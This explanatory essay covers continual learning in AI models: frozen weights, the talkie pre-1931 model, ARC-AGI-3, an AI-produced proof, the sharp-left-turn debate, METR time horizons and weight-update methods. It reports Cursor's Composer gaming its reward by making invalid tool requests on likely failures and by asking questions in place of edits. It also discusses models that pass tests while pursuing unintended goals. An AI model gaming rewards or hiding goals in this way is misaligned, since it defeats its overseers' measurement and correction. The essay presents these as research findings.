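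Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter." Byrnes imagines sealing the datacenter for a century, with no new models arriving. If the geniuses were people, he expects they would emerge with whole new sciences. He doesn't think models with frozen weights would, even with very long context windows, because each new idea would have to build on others that were also missing from their weights.

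### A model from 1930 meets Python

A model trained only on old text comes close to the linear algebra experiment. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a model with 13 billion weights that they trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. The text includes books, newspapers, patents and court decisions, but nothing about digital computers, which didn't exist yet.

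They tested a series of such models on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems in Python. Each model was given a few randomly chosen Python functions as examples and had 100 tries at every problem, which counted as solved if any try worked. The models still solved far fewer problems than models of the same design trained on the modern web, which contains code. Every correct answer was either a single simple line, such as adding two inputs, or a slight change to one of the examples. In the most impressive case, talkie was given a function that encoded a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

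The writer Robin Sloan (2026), in *Talkie and Claude (no, the other one)*, says that a smart person from the 1930s could learn Python without much trouble, but talkie can't really. Sloan also asked talkie whether there was a link between electric circuits and the logic of George Boole, and it answered that there was none. Claude Shannon showed in the late 1930s that there was, which helped make digital computers possible. Sloan called the test unfair, though, because nobody had trained talkie to reason at length.

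These results are what Byrnes would predict, but they are weak evidence for the prediction because the models were small and saw a handful of examples instead of a textbook. Much of their training text also came from bad scans. Levine and colleagues found that training on ordinary machine transcriptions gave only 30% of the performance that the same computing power achieved with human transcriptions, although simple cleaning raised this to 70%. Scores on the Python test started very low but rose slowly and steadily as the models got bigger, which fits the view that training can improve learning from context. As of April, the group planned to release a GPT-3-level model that summer.

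In a follow-up, *talkie-1930-coder*, the developer ricdomolm changed talkie's weights by fine-tuning it on 100,000 records of AI agents working on software problems, then tested it on 446 real repair tasks from public software projects. Over five runs, it solved between 16 and 23 tasks per run, an average of 4.48%. A model of the same kind that was first trained on modern web text and then given the same fine-tuning solved 5.75%. The margins of error overlap, so the model first trained on pre-1931 text did nearly as well as the one first trained on web text.

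The two tests differ too much to show that talkie could learn programming through its weights but not through its context. The fine-tuned model had 100,000 worked examples, while the model learning from context had a few short functions. Both fine-tuned models also failed about 19 tasks out of 20, and a test that hard could hide a large difference between them. But the follow-up does show that talkie's design wasn't what kept it from programming, because the same network did some real repair work once its weights had changed.

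### Games with no instructions

Most tests of AI models measure what the models can already do, and the Berkeley doctoral student Parth Asawa has complained that hardly anyone measures how much they learn. ARC-AGI-3, a partial exception, puts a model in a series of small interactive environments, like simple video games, without giving it the rules or the goal. The model has to work out what its actions do and what counts as winning, and then win. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, it reported that people could solve every environment, while the leading models scored under 1%.

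Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. The standard test setup lets a model carry forward the notes it selects, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A second setup, adapted to OpenAI's models, raised the same model's score to 99.9%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. In November, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on the adapted one. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup. Zvi Mowshowitz reported these November results in two newsletters that month.

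The 37-point gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores came from the software around the model, since the model was the same both times. Constantin's title presents this as a reason to discount the higher score. But the gap also suggests that poor handling of the context was hiding much of the model's ability to learn with frozen weights.

GPT-6 Astra's notes give some idea of how it learned. Gary Marcus's *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) quotes ARC Prize's description of one environment, in which the model wrote down the current level, the position of a rotating hub, the lengths of several mechanisms and what each control did. ARC Prize called this the most precise symbolic model of a new environment it had seen, and said GPT-6 Astra beat human performance on 96% of the levels. Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, was impressed, but said that nobody yet knew how robust the ability was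 and that too little was known about how the system works.

These scores count against part of Byrnes's case. He lists figuring out things that nobody has demonstrated as a mark of real continual learning, and models now do this in new environments by using notes instead of weight changes. But the environments are small. Each has a few rules based on concepts the model has already learned, such as movement and rotation, and the model can use its notes because they rely on familiar concepts too. A linear algebra textbook would contain far more ideas, and most of them would depend on other new ones.

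The rise from under 1% also came from new models with new weights, so it shows that developers have made models better at learning from context, as the replies to Byrnes predicted. Some of the newest results may also involve weight changes during the test. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Tufa Labs won a separate ARC-AGI-3 competition with a score of 72.56%. Faisal credits progress in the competitions partly to "test-time adaptation," which can include updating the weights.

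### A proof with a new construction

When Byrnes made his argument, he could say that mathematicians generally agreed that language models hadn't come up with useful new concepts. Models have since begun to produce new mathematical results. In May 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), the proof was innovative because it used ideas from a distant part of mathematics. People could have made that connection but hadn't, so the result shows how much a model can do with concepts already in its weights.

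On October 6, OpenAI released results on 372 mathematical problems, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, proposed by the computer scientist Subhash Khot. A unique game is a list of constraints on pairs of unknowns, where the value of one unknown in a pair determines the other. An example is "x is 2 more than y," with numbers that wrap around after 5. If some assignment satisfies every constraint, it is easy to find by guessing one value and following the consequences. The conjecture concerns lists in which a few constraints must fail. For any small number ε, if the unknowns can take enough different values, it is NP-hard to distinguish lists where at least a share 1 − ε of the constraints can hold together from lists where at most a share ε can. Computer scientists expect no fast general method for NP-hard problems.

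Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked toward a proof for many years, read the manuscript that evening. In messages to Aaronson, some of which he published in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), she said the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code." A code here is a redundant way of writing information so that a quick test can detect errors. This one was recursive and was neither of the two familiar options she named, though she suspected that a more natural code might also work. Aaronson mentions other results that surprised specialists, including a faster way to multiply matrices that takes a completely different approach from earlier methods.

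The new code is harder to explain as a connection between existing ideas. If the model's weights stayed fixed while it worked, the code existed only in its context until the proof was finished. The model had to define the code, keep using it and prove things about it. The proof-checking program Lean has confirmed the result. A model that couldn't understand new concepts as it worked could hardly have produced such a proof.

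Moshkovitz's messages also contain a smaller piece of evidence. She found the manuscript so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help, so she asked GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's public model, what one part of the construction guaranteed. It gave a reasonable answer by combining statements from all over the paper. Astra came out before the date on the manuscript, so its weights are unlikely to have contained anything about the new code. It made some sense of an unfamiliar construction by reading about it, although answering a question about a construction is easier than building on it.

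Byrnes could reply that the code is a new arrangement of familiar parts. He similarly points out that anyone can picture a pink fuzzy microphone falling from a helicopter into a stadium full of rabbits without learning anything. The model had certainly trained on decades of work about codes, tests and recursion. But the inventors of linear algebra also started from familiar parts, since a matrix is a table of numbers with a rule for multiplying it. The difference between a new concept and a new arrangement of old ones seems to be one of degree, and Byrnes doesn't specify in his argument how much novelty is too much. Still, the new definitions in one paper amount to much less than a whole field.

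He has also pointed out that people developed mathematics without proof checkers. A checker lets a developer keep the attempts that work and discard the rest, and OpenAI's model had many chances. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that it worked on about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt each, so the 372 with published results are about 9% of them. In a field without a checker, a model that relies on its own notes could build on its earlier mistakes. But a checker can only reject bad ideas, and the model had to come up with the new code itself.

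The October results therefore undercut Byrnes's remark that models hadn't produced new concepts, and they make the strongest form of his claim about context hard to defend. They don't settle what would happen with a field as deep as linear algebra, in which nearly every idea depends on others that are also new to the model. Testing that would require a powerful model with no knowledge of the field, which is hard to make. Levine and colleagues estimate that they can collect well over a trillion tokens of pre-1931 text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Filtering modern text would leave more to train on, but linear algebra is used throughout physics, statistics and programming, so removing all of it would take away much of what makes a model capable. Filters also miss some of the text they are meant to remove. The smaller, earlier version of talkie, which was supposed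 to have no knowledge of anything after 1930, could name the president in 1936 and some of the laws he signed.

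## When and where do new abilities appear in people and in models?

The people who invented linear algebra in the 1800s had brains much like those of hunter-gatherers 100,000 years earlier, but human abilities had grown enormously in between. In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares used this growth as a warning about AI. Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, quotes both of their essays at length and reviews the debate that followed.

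Yudkowsky claimed that "capabilities generalize further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far." Alignment means how well a system's goals match the ones its makers intended. He argued that evidence from the world corrects false beliefs but not unwanted goals. If an engineer has a wrong theory of combustion, the rocket will explode and reveal the error. Nothing similar happens to a system that behaves well in every test but would pursue a different goal in situations the tests don't cover.

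Soares guessed that some team will eventually have an AI that generalizes well enough to master physics, bioengineering and psychology, probably without training for its most skilled feats. Similarly, people reached the Moon without generations of natural selection for rocket engineering. Soares used the term "sharp left turn" for the moment when an AI's abilities jump in this way and its alignment doesn't keep up.

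### Two ways to match people with models

Soares compares training to evolution. Gradient descent changes weights a little at each step, much as natural selection changes genes a little in each generation. Either process can produce something that learns much faster than the process itself, as evolution did with the brain and training has so far done with in-context learning.

Byrnes prefers to compare a human lifetime to training and an adult to the trained model. The genome then corresponds to the code that sets up the network and trains it. Evolution corresponds, at most, to the developers' search for better designs and settings, such as the learning rate.

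| In people | If evolution corresponds to training | If a lifetime corresponds to training |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Training | The search for better designs and settings |
| The genome | The weights | The training code |
| Learning over a lifetime | In-context learning, helped by notes | Training |
| An adult's knowledge | What the model has in its context and notes | The weights at release |
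| Nearest thing to frozen weights | Genes, which stay nearly the same for life | Synapses that stopped changing in adulthood |

If a model's training corresponds to human evolution, frozen weights hardly limit the abilities it can gain later. People's genes don't change when they learn to read, and the people who built the first cities had almost the same genome as those who build spacecraft. A model could likewise become much more capable during use, and tests at release would miss those later abilities. This depends on the context window doing for a model what decades of synaptic change do for a person. Models can use their context to work out the rules of small, unfamiliar games, but nobody has shown that they can learn a whole new field this way.

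If a model's training corresponds to a human lifetime, most of the model's learning ends when it is released with frozen weights. Any leap in ability would then happen in the developer's data center, where the developer could see it before the public did.

For today's models, training is more like a human lifetime of learning than like evolution. A model's weights contain French grammar and linear algebra but genes don't, so a newly released model has much more in common with an educated adult than with a newborn. The comparison is inexact because adults keep learning through changes in their synapses, while a released model's weights are frozen and it adapts quickly through its context.

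The choice also affects what the Moon landing is evidence for. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that ancient and modern people are separate training runs of a similar system on different data. A rocket engineer's brain trained for 20 years on arithmetic, physics and engineering, rather than training on the savanna and then coping with rockets. On this view, human history shows that one learning method works in a huge range of fields, as long as learning continues. It is much weaker evidence of how well a trained system copes with a new field after its learning has stopped.

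### What culture saved

Pope also attributes the sudden growth of human abilities to culture. In most species, nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only its genes carry anything over to the next generation. Human culture let parents pass on some of what they had learned, so each generation could start from better material than the last.

Pope estimated how much this mattered by assuming that a brain makes two updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years:

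2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion updates

Natural selection makes one update in that time. If only one part in 10,000 of what people learn survives as culture, then culture still gains

1.26 billion / 10,000 ≈ 126,000

updates per generation, or about 100,000 times as many as evolution. The calculation counts a brain update as equal to an evolutionary one, though Pope thinks the brain's is probably better. The share that survives is a guess, but a much smaller one would lead to a similar conclusion. With one part in 100 million, culture would still be about 13 times as fast.

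Pope sees no comparable waste in AI training. Developers don't train millions of small models for billions of steps each, delete them all and then slightly adjust the design. They put most of their computing power into one large model. Pope acknowledges that each new model starts from scratch, but argues that there is little to recover because each leading model uses far more computation than the one before. If every model used ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier ones together would have used

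1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1,000 + … = 1/9

as much as the newest. Even if each model used only twice as much as the last, the total would just equal the newest model's share, so perfect reuse would double the available computation. A doubling is tiny next to a factor of 100,000.

This calculation leaves out what models learn in use. Anything they don't save in a note is lost, much as what an animal without culture learns is lost when it dies. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, made a similar point by suggesting that people explain something new to GPT-4, then open a new chat and check whether it still has the information. The amount worth saving is hard to estimate because thousands of sessions may rediscover the same trick, and much of what an agent finds out, such as the freight company's double rounding, is useful to only one customer.

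### Is human history evidence at all?

Pope compares evolution to a carmaker whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. He argues that other carmakers have nothing to learn from this, since they would never do the same. Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed in *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023). He argued that if civilization had progressed slowly and steadily over millions of years, people would reasonably expect a smoother path for AI, so the sudden leap must be some evidence about AI. He also asked why an AI's inner learning would need billions of times more optimization than its training to cause trouble, when being better at the relevant work might be enough.

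Pope answered in terms of probability. Let G be the hypothesis that learning systems in general tend to leap ahead in this way. The human leap supports G by the ratio

P(leap | G) / P(leap | not G)

If the leap would have been very unlikely without G, this ratio is large. But if culture alone was bound to cause the leap, both probabilities are close to 1 and the leap is no evidence for G. Pope says this also defeats attempts to save the analogy by changing its parts, such as by putting programmers in evolution's place, because programmers choose learning methods for very different reasons.

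The strength of the argument depends on how well culture alone explains the leap. Suppose someone thinks culture alone had a 70% chance of producing the leap, and that G would have made it certain. The leap is then weak evidence for G, with a likelihood ratio of 1/0.7, or about 1.4.

Kulveit doubts that explanation. Animals had ways to pass things on long before people did, including imitation, parental teaching and changes to their surroundings, such as beaver dams. In two regions of the monkey brain, about 10% of the cells are mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey does something and when it sees another do it. Neuroscientists disagree about what these cells do, but Kulveit takes them as a sign that evolution had already strongly favored imitation. If that is right, it would be strange for such a large gain to have gone unused.

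The decisive event may instead have been a particular invention, such as symbolic language, or the point at which ideas began to spread and compete on their own. Kulveit imagines a world in which the first human ancestor to repeat a certain string of 128 bits gains a magic spell. The ancestors could already teach one another a great deal and lacked only the string. AI could make a similar leap even if training wastes nothing.

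One critic replied that, without symbolic language, none of the animal channels can carry general knowledge about the world. Kulveit thought this supported the objection, since language is the kind of invention that could arrive suddenly. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* presents the lack of agreement about which innovation mattered as a reason for caution about AI too. Kulveit's doubts undercut Pope's claim that evolution has no place in forecasts about AI, but they don't restore Soares's confident analogy, and Kulveit is also skeptical of strong conclusions from human evolution.

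### Generation, selection and accumulation

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, but thinks passing on knowledge is only part of what made people so capable. Progress also requires people to generate new ideas, select the ones that work, and keep building on them without a fixed limit. Without selection, nonsense can spread as easily as knowledge. Pope's account deals mainly with generating and transmitting ideas, which language models already do well.

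Byrnes imagines a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with paper and pens. They receive no new data but come out knowing more mathematics. They judge ideas partly by whether an idea is plausible, elegant and consistent with what they already know, and this judgment improves with practice. AlphaZero also improved without human data, but a chess program determined who had won each game. Few fields have such a reliable way to check results, and law, military strategy and running a business certainly don't.

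In 2025 Byrnes wrote that no released model combined generation, selection and accumulation to any significant degree. The models mainly lacked selection whose results accumulate. A person who realizes that a belief is wrong can drop it for good, and a scientific community removes refuted ideas from its textbooks. A released model might identify the same error in a thousand separate chats and make it again in the next one. Its gains could accumulate only within a context window or when the developer trained the model further.

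Byrnes noted that AI had not independently proved any long-standing mathematical conjecture, but models have since proved several. In mathematics, a proof checker can select the valid proofs, and a model can build on its own results within a long session.

Models still seem weak at selection when they have no checker. METR recently gave models tasks that call for judgment, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarizes the results. In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two tasks, but they are close to what Byrnes had in mind.

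Deployed models can now accumulate knowledge somewhat more easily. The freight company's agent can correct a wrong note in its folder, and later sessions will start from the corrected version. This is a modest form of the accumulation that Byrnes said released models lacked, though notes work better for facts than for judgment.

### When gains arrive, and who gets them

The differences in timing and place are easier to see side by side.

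| | One person | A culture | A model with frozen weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| When abilities grow | Throughout life, with practice | Over generations | Mainly in training, before release |
| Where the gains are | Synapses | People, books, tools and institutions | Weights, plus context and notes during use |
| Who benefits | That person, and later any students | Whoever takes the time to learn | Every copy at once |
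| What an early test can show | Little about abilities 20 years later | Little about the next century | Most of what the weights can do with the tools in the test |

At the freight company, the engineer improves gradually, while the agent's biggest improvement comes all at once with the new version in the fourth month. Every other customer who switches to that version gets the same improvement the same morning. The engineer's progress with the billing system doesn't help anyone at other companies, and even a colleague at the next desk would need months to catch up.

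Frozen weights make safety testing easier. People keep learning, so nobody can examine a child and find out what she will be able to do at 40. Byrnes illustrates the problem with Ev, a fictional designer who creates humans 100,000 years ago, tests them in Africa at that time, and returns in 2025. Her tests would have revealed nothing about video games or weight-loss drugs, because people invented them later. Byrnes concludes that tests before release can't give much confidence about an AI that keeps discovering new options. Frozen weights reduce this problem but don't remove it, because a system can still accumulate notes and its surroundings can change.

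A model's abilities can also rise after release without any learning, if someone gives it better tools, writes a better prompt or lets it reason for longer. For example, different software greatly raised GPT-6 Astra's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Such changes don't always help. METR found no significant difference when it ran Claude Opus 4.5 inside Anthropic's own coding tool, according to *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*.

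Longer reasoning seems to have had a broader effect. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on several measures around the time the first reasoning models came out in 2024. But developers had trained those models to reason, so training accounts for part of the speedup. Epoch AI also warns that the speedup may not extend to work that is hard to check.

These gains resemble giving an adult a calculator or an extra hour in an exam. They can be large, and testers who use worse software or allow less time will miss them. But they don't grow with the model's experience. An agent given a better search tool will be no better at using it days later unless it has kept notes.

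### What one model leaves to the next

Learning accumulates across a series of frozen models, somewhat as it does in a culture. Developers can train a new model on records of how people used the old one, and this cycle can be short, as it is for Cursor's coding model. People also publish what they discover with a model's help, and the next model trains on it.

Models also help to build their successors. In 2023, Pope named this as one of two ways AI progress might still speed up sharply, along with AI systems gathering their own training data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far this had gone at one company. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports its main finding, that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible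 range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the increase. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

Pope expected any such speedup to be less abrupt than the human one, and so far it has been, with a doubling compared to a factor of 100,000. But the speedup may grow. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In 2023, Mowshowitz argued that AIs improving AI closely resemble people working out how to teach other people, and that a change over a few years would be sharp enough to matter.

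Frozen weights therefore don't rule out a leap in ability like the human one. Each model could stay fixed from release to retirement while code, data and research results accumulated, and the gains would appear in new models. If the models doing the research worked inside the company, much of the leap could happen before outsiders had anything to test.

### Longer tasks with each new model

METR's time horizons are the best-known measure of how fast abilities have grown. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. METR has people and models attempt the same tasks, mostly in software, and then fits a curve. In simplified form, the probability that a model completes a task that takes a person time t is

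P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where h is the time horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half.

In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons now double about every 3.6 months, or grow roughly tenfold a year. Public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, they usually match or beat the skilled people it tested.

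The trend in time horizons is more certain than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's earlier data, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Difficulty for models also doesn't rise evenly with task length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for models as tasks that take 30. A model can therefore go from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

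A 27-hour task requires some learning during use. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task. A model with a long horizon must therefore be able to build on its own work over a long task with its weights fixed, which is more than many skeptics expected.

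But the growth in METR's chart comes from new models replacing old ones. Each point is a different model, so the chart can't show whether any model improved with months of use. METR also designs its tasks to be self-contained, so neither people nor models need prior knowledge of a project. It says a two-hour task is best understood as one a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours.

This leaves out the freight company engineer's main advantage, familiarity with the code. In a small comparison by Kwa and colleagues, experienced maintainers worked 5 to 18 times faster than newcomers. If that gap held for longer tasks, a maintainer might finish 27 hours of a newcomer's work in about 1.5 to 5.5 hours.

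Work inside AI companies suggests a similar gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's results with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam attributes this to real work being much messier than a benchmark. Some of the difference could also come from background knowledge that employees have and models lack, but these figures can't separate the two causes.

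To test directly whether an agent learns on the job, researchers could give it comparable tasks in one code base after a day, a week and six months, and compare its progress with an engineer's. METR normally runs an agent six independent times on each task, so nothing the agent learns in one run can help it in the next.

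## How can a deployed model's weights be updated from experience, and how well does it work?

If a test showed that the freight company's agent wasn't learning on the job, an obvious remedy would be to train its weights on its own sessions. Every night, a program could collect the day's bugs, fixes and corrections and train the model on them with gradient descent. Researchers have tried this kind of training on neural networks for decades, and it tends to go wrong in two ways.

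### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

Catastrophic forgetting damages old abilities, as when Rumelhart's network lost what it had learned about robins, but training on many tasks in a row also makes a network worse at learning new ones. This second problem, called loss of plasticity, occurs even if nobody needs the network to remember the old tasks. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare et al., 2024) demonstrated it in image recognition and reinforcement learning. Standard networks declined until they learned no better than a shallow network, which has very few layers. Continually resetting a small share of the least-used units to random values prevented the decline.

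Either problem would spoil the nightly training. After a few months, the agent might write worse Python than it did at release, or it might learn almost nothing from further training.

Andrew Lampinen argues in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* that forgetting and loss of plasticity are smaller problems than they once looked. Some forgetting is recoverable because the damage is worst near the output, so a network that fails an old task often still represents the relevant information in its earlier layers. Retraining only the output layers can restore the old ability fairly easily. Common techniques such as weight decay, which keeps pulling weights toward zero, reduce loss of plasticity. Some researchers also attribute these problems partly to experiments that switch abruptly between tasks, while the real world usually changes more gradually.

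Lampinen's main evidence against catastrophic forgetting in large language models is that they already go through several very different kinds of training in a row, from web text to example conversations to rewards for solving problems. If forgetting were catastrophic at that scale, the later stages would ruin what the models learned in the earlier ones. Wider networks forget less, partly because the weight changes from different tasks conflict less. Pretraining also reduces forgetting, especially in larger models.

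This is good evidence that a large network can withstand a planned series of training stages. Developers choose the data for each stage, mix in older material where needed, and can return to an earlier version if something breaks. An agent's own experience is less orderly. The freight company's agent, for example, would get three weeks of rounding bugs and then a month of delivery dates.

Lampinen thinks the harder problem is getting each lesson to help with the next, which a method could fail to do even if it prevented all forgetting. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts will learn another one faster, and may understand the earlier ones better as a result. Language models have trained on an enormous number of tasks, but they learn new fields less quickly and reliably than that much training would suggest.

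### Training a model to do without its notes

Suppose the agent answers questions about rounding correctly when its notes are in the context window, but not otherwise. Context distillation trains it to give the same answers without the notes. The developer uses two copies of the model. The teacher gets the notes c along with a question x, while the student gets only the question. Training then adjusts the student's weights θ′ to

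minimize the average over x of KL( p_θ(y | x, c) ‖ p_θ′(y | x) )

Here p is the probability that a model gives to an answer y, and θ stands for the original weights. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero only when they match. Say the teacher gives "twice" a probability of 0.9 and "once" 0.1, while the untrained student has them the other way round. The divergence is

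0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9) ≈ 1.76

If training brings the student to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence falls to about 0.04.

Context distillation has two advantages over fine-tuning on the notes themselves. First, the student trains on answers to questions, so the developer can include questions that reverse a fact or combine several facts, which models often get wrong after ordinary fine-tuning. Second, the student trains without the notes in its context. Notes in context could make the answers so predictable that the weights would hardly change, as context did in Russin and colleagues' networks.

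The drawback is the time it takes. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) measured this on Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion weights. It also measured how much of its score on reading questions the model kept without the passage. In a sample of 100, training on 20 machine-written questions per passage preserved 51% of the score and took about two minutes. Training on 100 questions per passage preserved 65% but took more than ten minutes. Training on the actual test question preserved 99%, but developers rarely know in advance what users will ask.

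### Adapters from a single reading

A developer doesn't have to change all of a model's weights. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves each table of weights W as it is and adds the product of two thin tables:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million numbers. A 4,000-by-8 table B and an 8-by-4,000 table A together contain 64,000, or 0.4% as many. Engineers call the added tables an adapter. A company can store a separate adapter for each customer, and removing the adapter restores the original model.

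Charakorn and colleagues trained a second network, called a hypernetwork, to produce adapters directly. They trained it on many documents with context distillation as the goal, so it can do in one pass what distillation does in many steps. The software runs a document through the frozen language model and records the activity in each layer. The hypernetwork turns this record into an A and a B for each layer, which the software adds to the weights. On the same 100 passages, this method preserved 87% of the in-context score and took less than a tenth of a second per passage.

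It also worked on texts much longer than those the hypernetwork had trained on, which had at most 256 tokens. In one test, the researchers hid a four-digit number in filler text, and the adapted model could recall it almost perfectly from 40,000 tokens, five times what fits in Gemma 2's context window. Recalling one number is an easy task, though. The researchers also suspect that an adapter may lead the model to treat every later question as if it were about the document.

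The same approach now works on much larger models, at least in a basic test. In *Internalizer*, Devine, Ryan and colleagues (2026) trained most of their hypernetwork on small models and then connected it to DeepSeek v4 Flash, which has 284 billion weights. They gave the model documents of up to 4,096 tokens as adapters and measured how often its top guess for the next token was right, given the correct preceding text. Accuracy was 84.9% with the adapter and 63.4% without it. They haven't yet reported whether the model can use the documents' contents for real work.

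Generated adapters can store both documents and corrections. With *vSFT* (2026), a supervisor tells an agent in words what it did wrong, and a hypernetwork turns the comment into a weight update while the agent is in use.

### Layers that learn at different speeds

A network can also be designed to change some of its own weights as it runs. Google researchers described one such network, Titans, at the end of 2024. It uses ordinary attention for recent text and a separate memory module whose weights keep changing while the model reads. When the module predicts an input badly, it takes a small gradient step to store that input. Old associations gradually fade. The rest of the model learns during training how to use the module, including how fast it should learn and forget.

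Nested Learning, by the same researchers, goes further with a design called Hope. A standard transformer has only two speeds, since attention adapts to every token and the other weights don't change during use. Hope adds a chain of blocks that update at speeds in between, some often and others rarely. This resembles the division between hippocampus and neocortex, but with more than two levels.

The researchers tested the chain of blocks by having a model learn to translate two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other from material in its context. With ordinary in-context learning, learning the second language badly damaged performance on the first. With three levels of blocks, the model did nearly as well as when it learned only one language. But the experiments were small. The largest Titans model had 760 million weights and the largest Hope model 1.3 billion, although they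 also added the blocks to a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights.

Sparse memory fine-tuning, which Jessy Lin and colleagues proposed in 2025, is another way to limit forgetting. The model has a large table of memory slots and uses only a few for each token. Training on new material changes only slots that the material uses, so most of what the model has stored stays the same.

### Learning from customers every five hours

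Cursor already trains its coding agent, Composer, on live use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the process. Each cycle starts with billions of tokens from users' sessions. Software turns the users' reactions into rewards, and reinforcement learning adjusts all of the model's weights. Cursor then tests the new version and releases it if nothing important has got worse. The cycle takes about five hours.

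In a comparison between versions of Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and responses came 10.3% faster. The gains are modest, but they came from real customers, whose reactions are hard to simulate.

During training, Composer also learned to exploit flaws in the scoring. At first, Cursor threw out any example in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as a garbled command. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a bad score. Cursor fixed this by counting such requests as failures. Later, Composer learned to ask the user questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that Composer was editing less and changed the reward.

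This is a kind of continual learning, but it differs greatly from how the freight company's engineer learns. Cursor's reward signal is noisy, so each update needs feedback from many sessions. An update can make Composer better at judging when to ask a question, because that comes up for thousands of customers, but it is unlikely to teach the model that one company stores prices in tenths of a cent. Cursor is exploring versions for particular organizations, which would be closer to how the engineer learns.

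### When do the weights have to change?

Updating a prompt can take seconds, so a company needs a good reason to train a model instead. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026) compared eight methods on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights. Two left the weights unchanged. One of these kept rewriting the model's instructions, and the other kept a playbook of advice. Four methods changed all the weights: ordinary fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and two kinds of self-distillation. Of the last two, one compressed material into a small added component, and the other made temporary weight changes for each input.

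In the first experiment, the model learned to use software tools, then to answer questions about company finances, then biology, with 500 examples of each. Rewriting the instructions raised the finance score by almost 40% during the finance stage, but nearly all of that gain disappeared after the biology stage. Something like catastrophic forgetting can therefore happen with prompts too. One form of self-distillation used the model's previous version as the teacher, which discouraged large changes. It was the only method that left all three scores at or above their starting levels.

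The second experiment tested facts that go out of date, using monthly copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026 to find facts that had changed and facts that had not. With self-distillation, the score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15, where 1 is perfect, because pulling the model toward its old beliefs also corrupted facts that should not have changed. Rewriting the instructions worked best for the changed facts, reaching a score of 0.24 by the end, but the score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. Reinforcement learning made smaller gains on the changed facts, about 1.6 points on average, without the same damage to the unchanged ones.

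Next, the model read companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020, year by year, and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall over the following 30 days. A single report is little help in predicting this, so the model had to learn a faint pattern from many. Self-distillation raised accuracy on future years to about 62%, though by then few future years were left to test. With reinforcement learning, accuracy fell because the rewards were mostly noise. Rewriting the instructions produced general advice about reading financial reports, which didn't help with later years.

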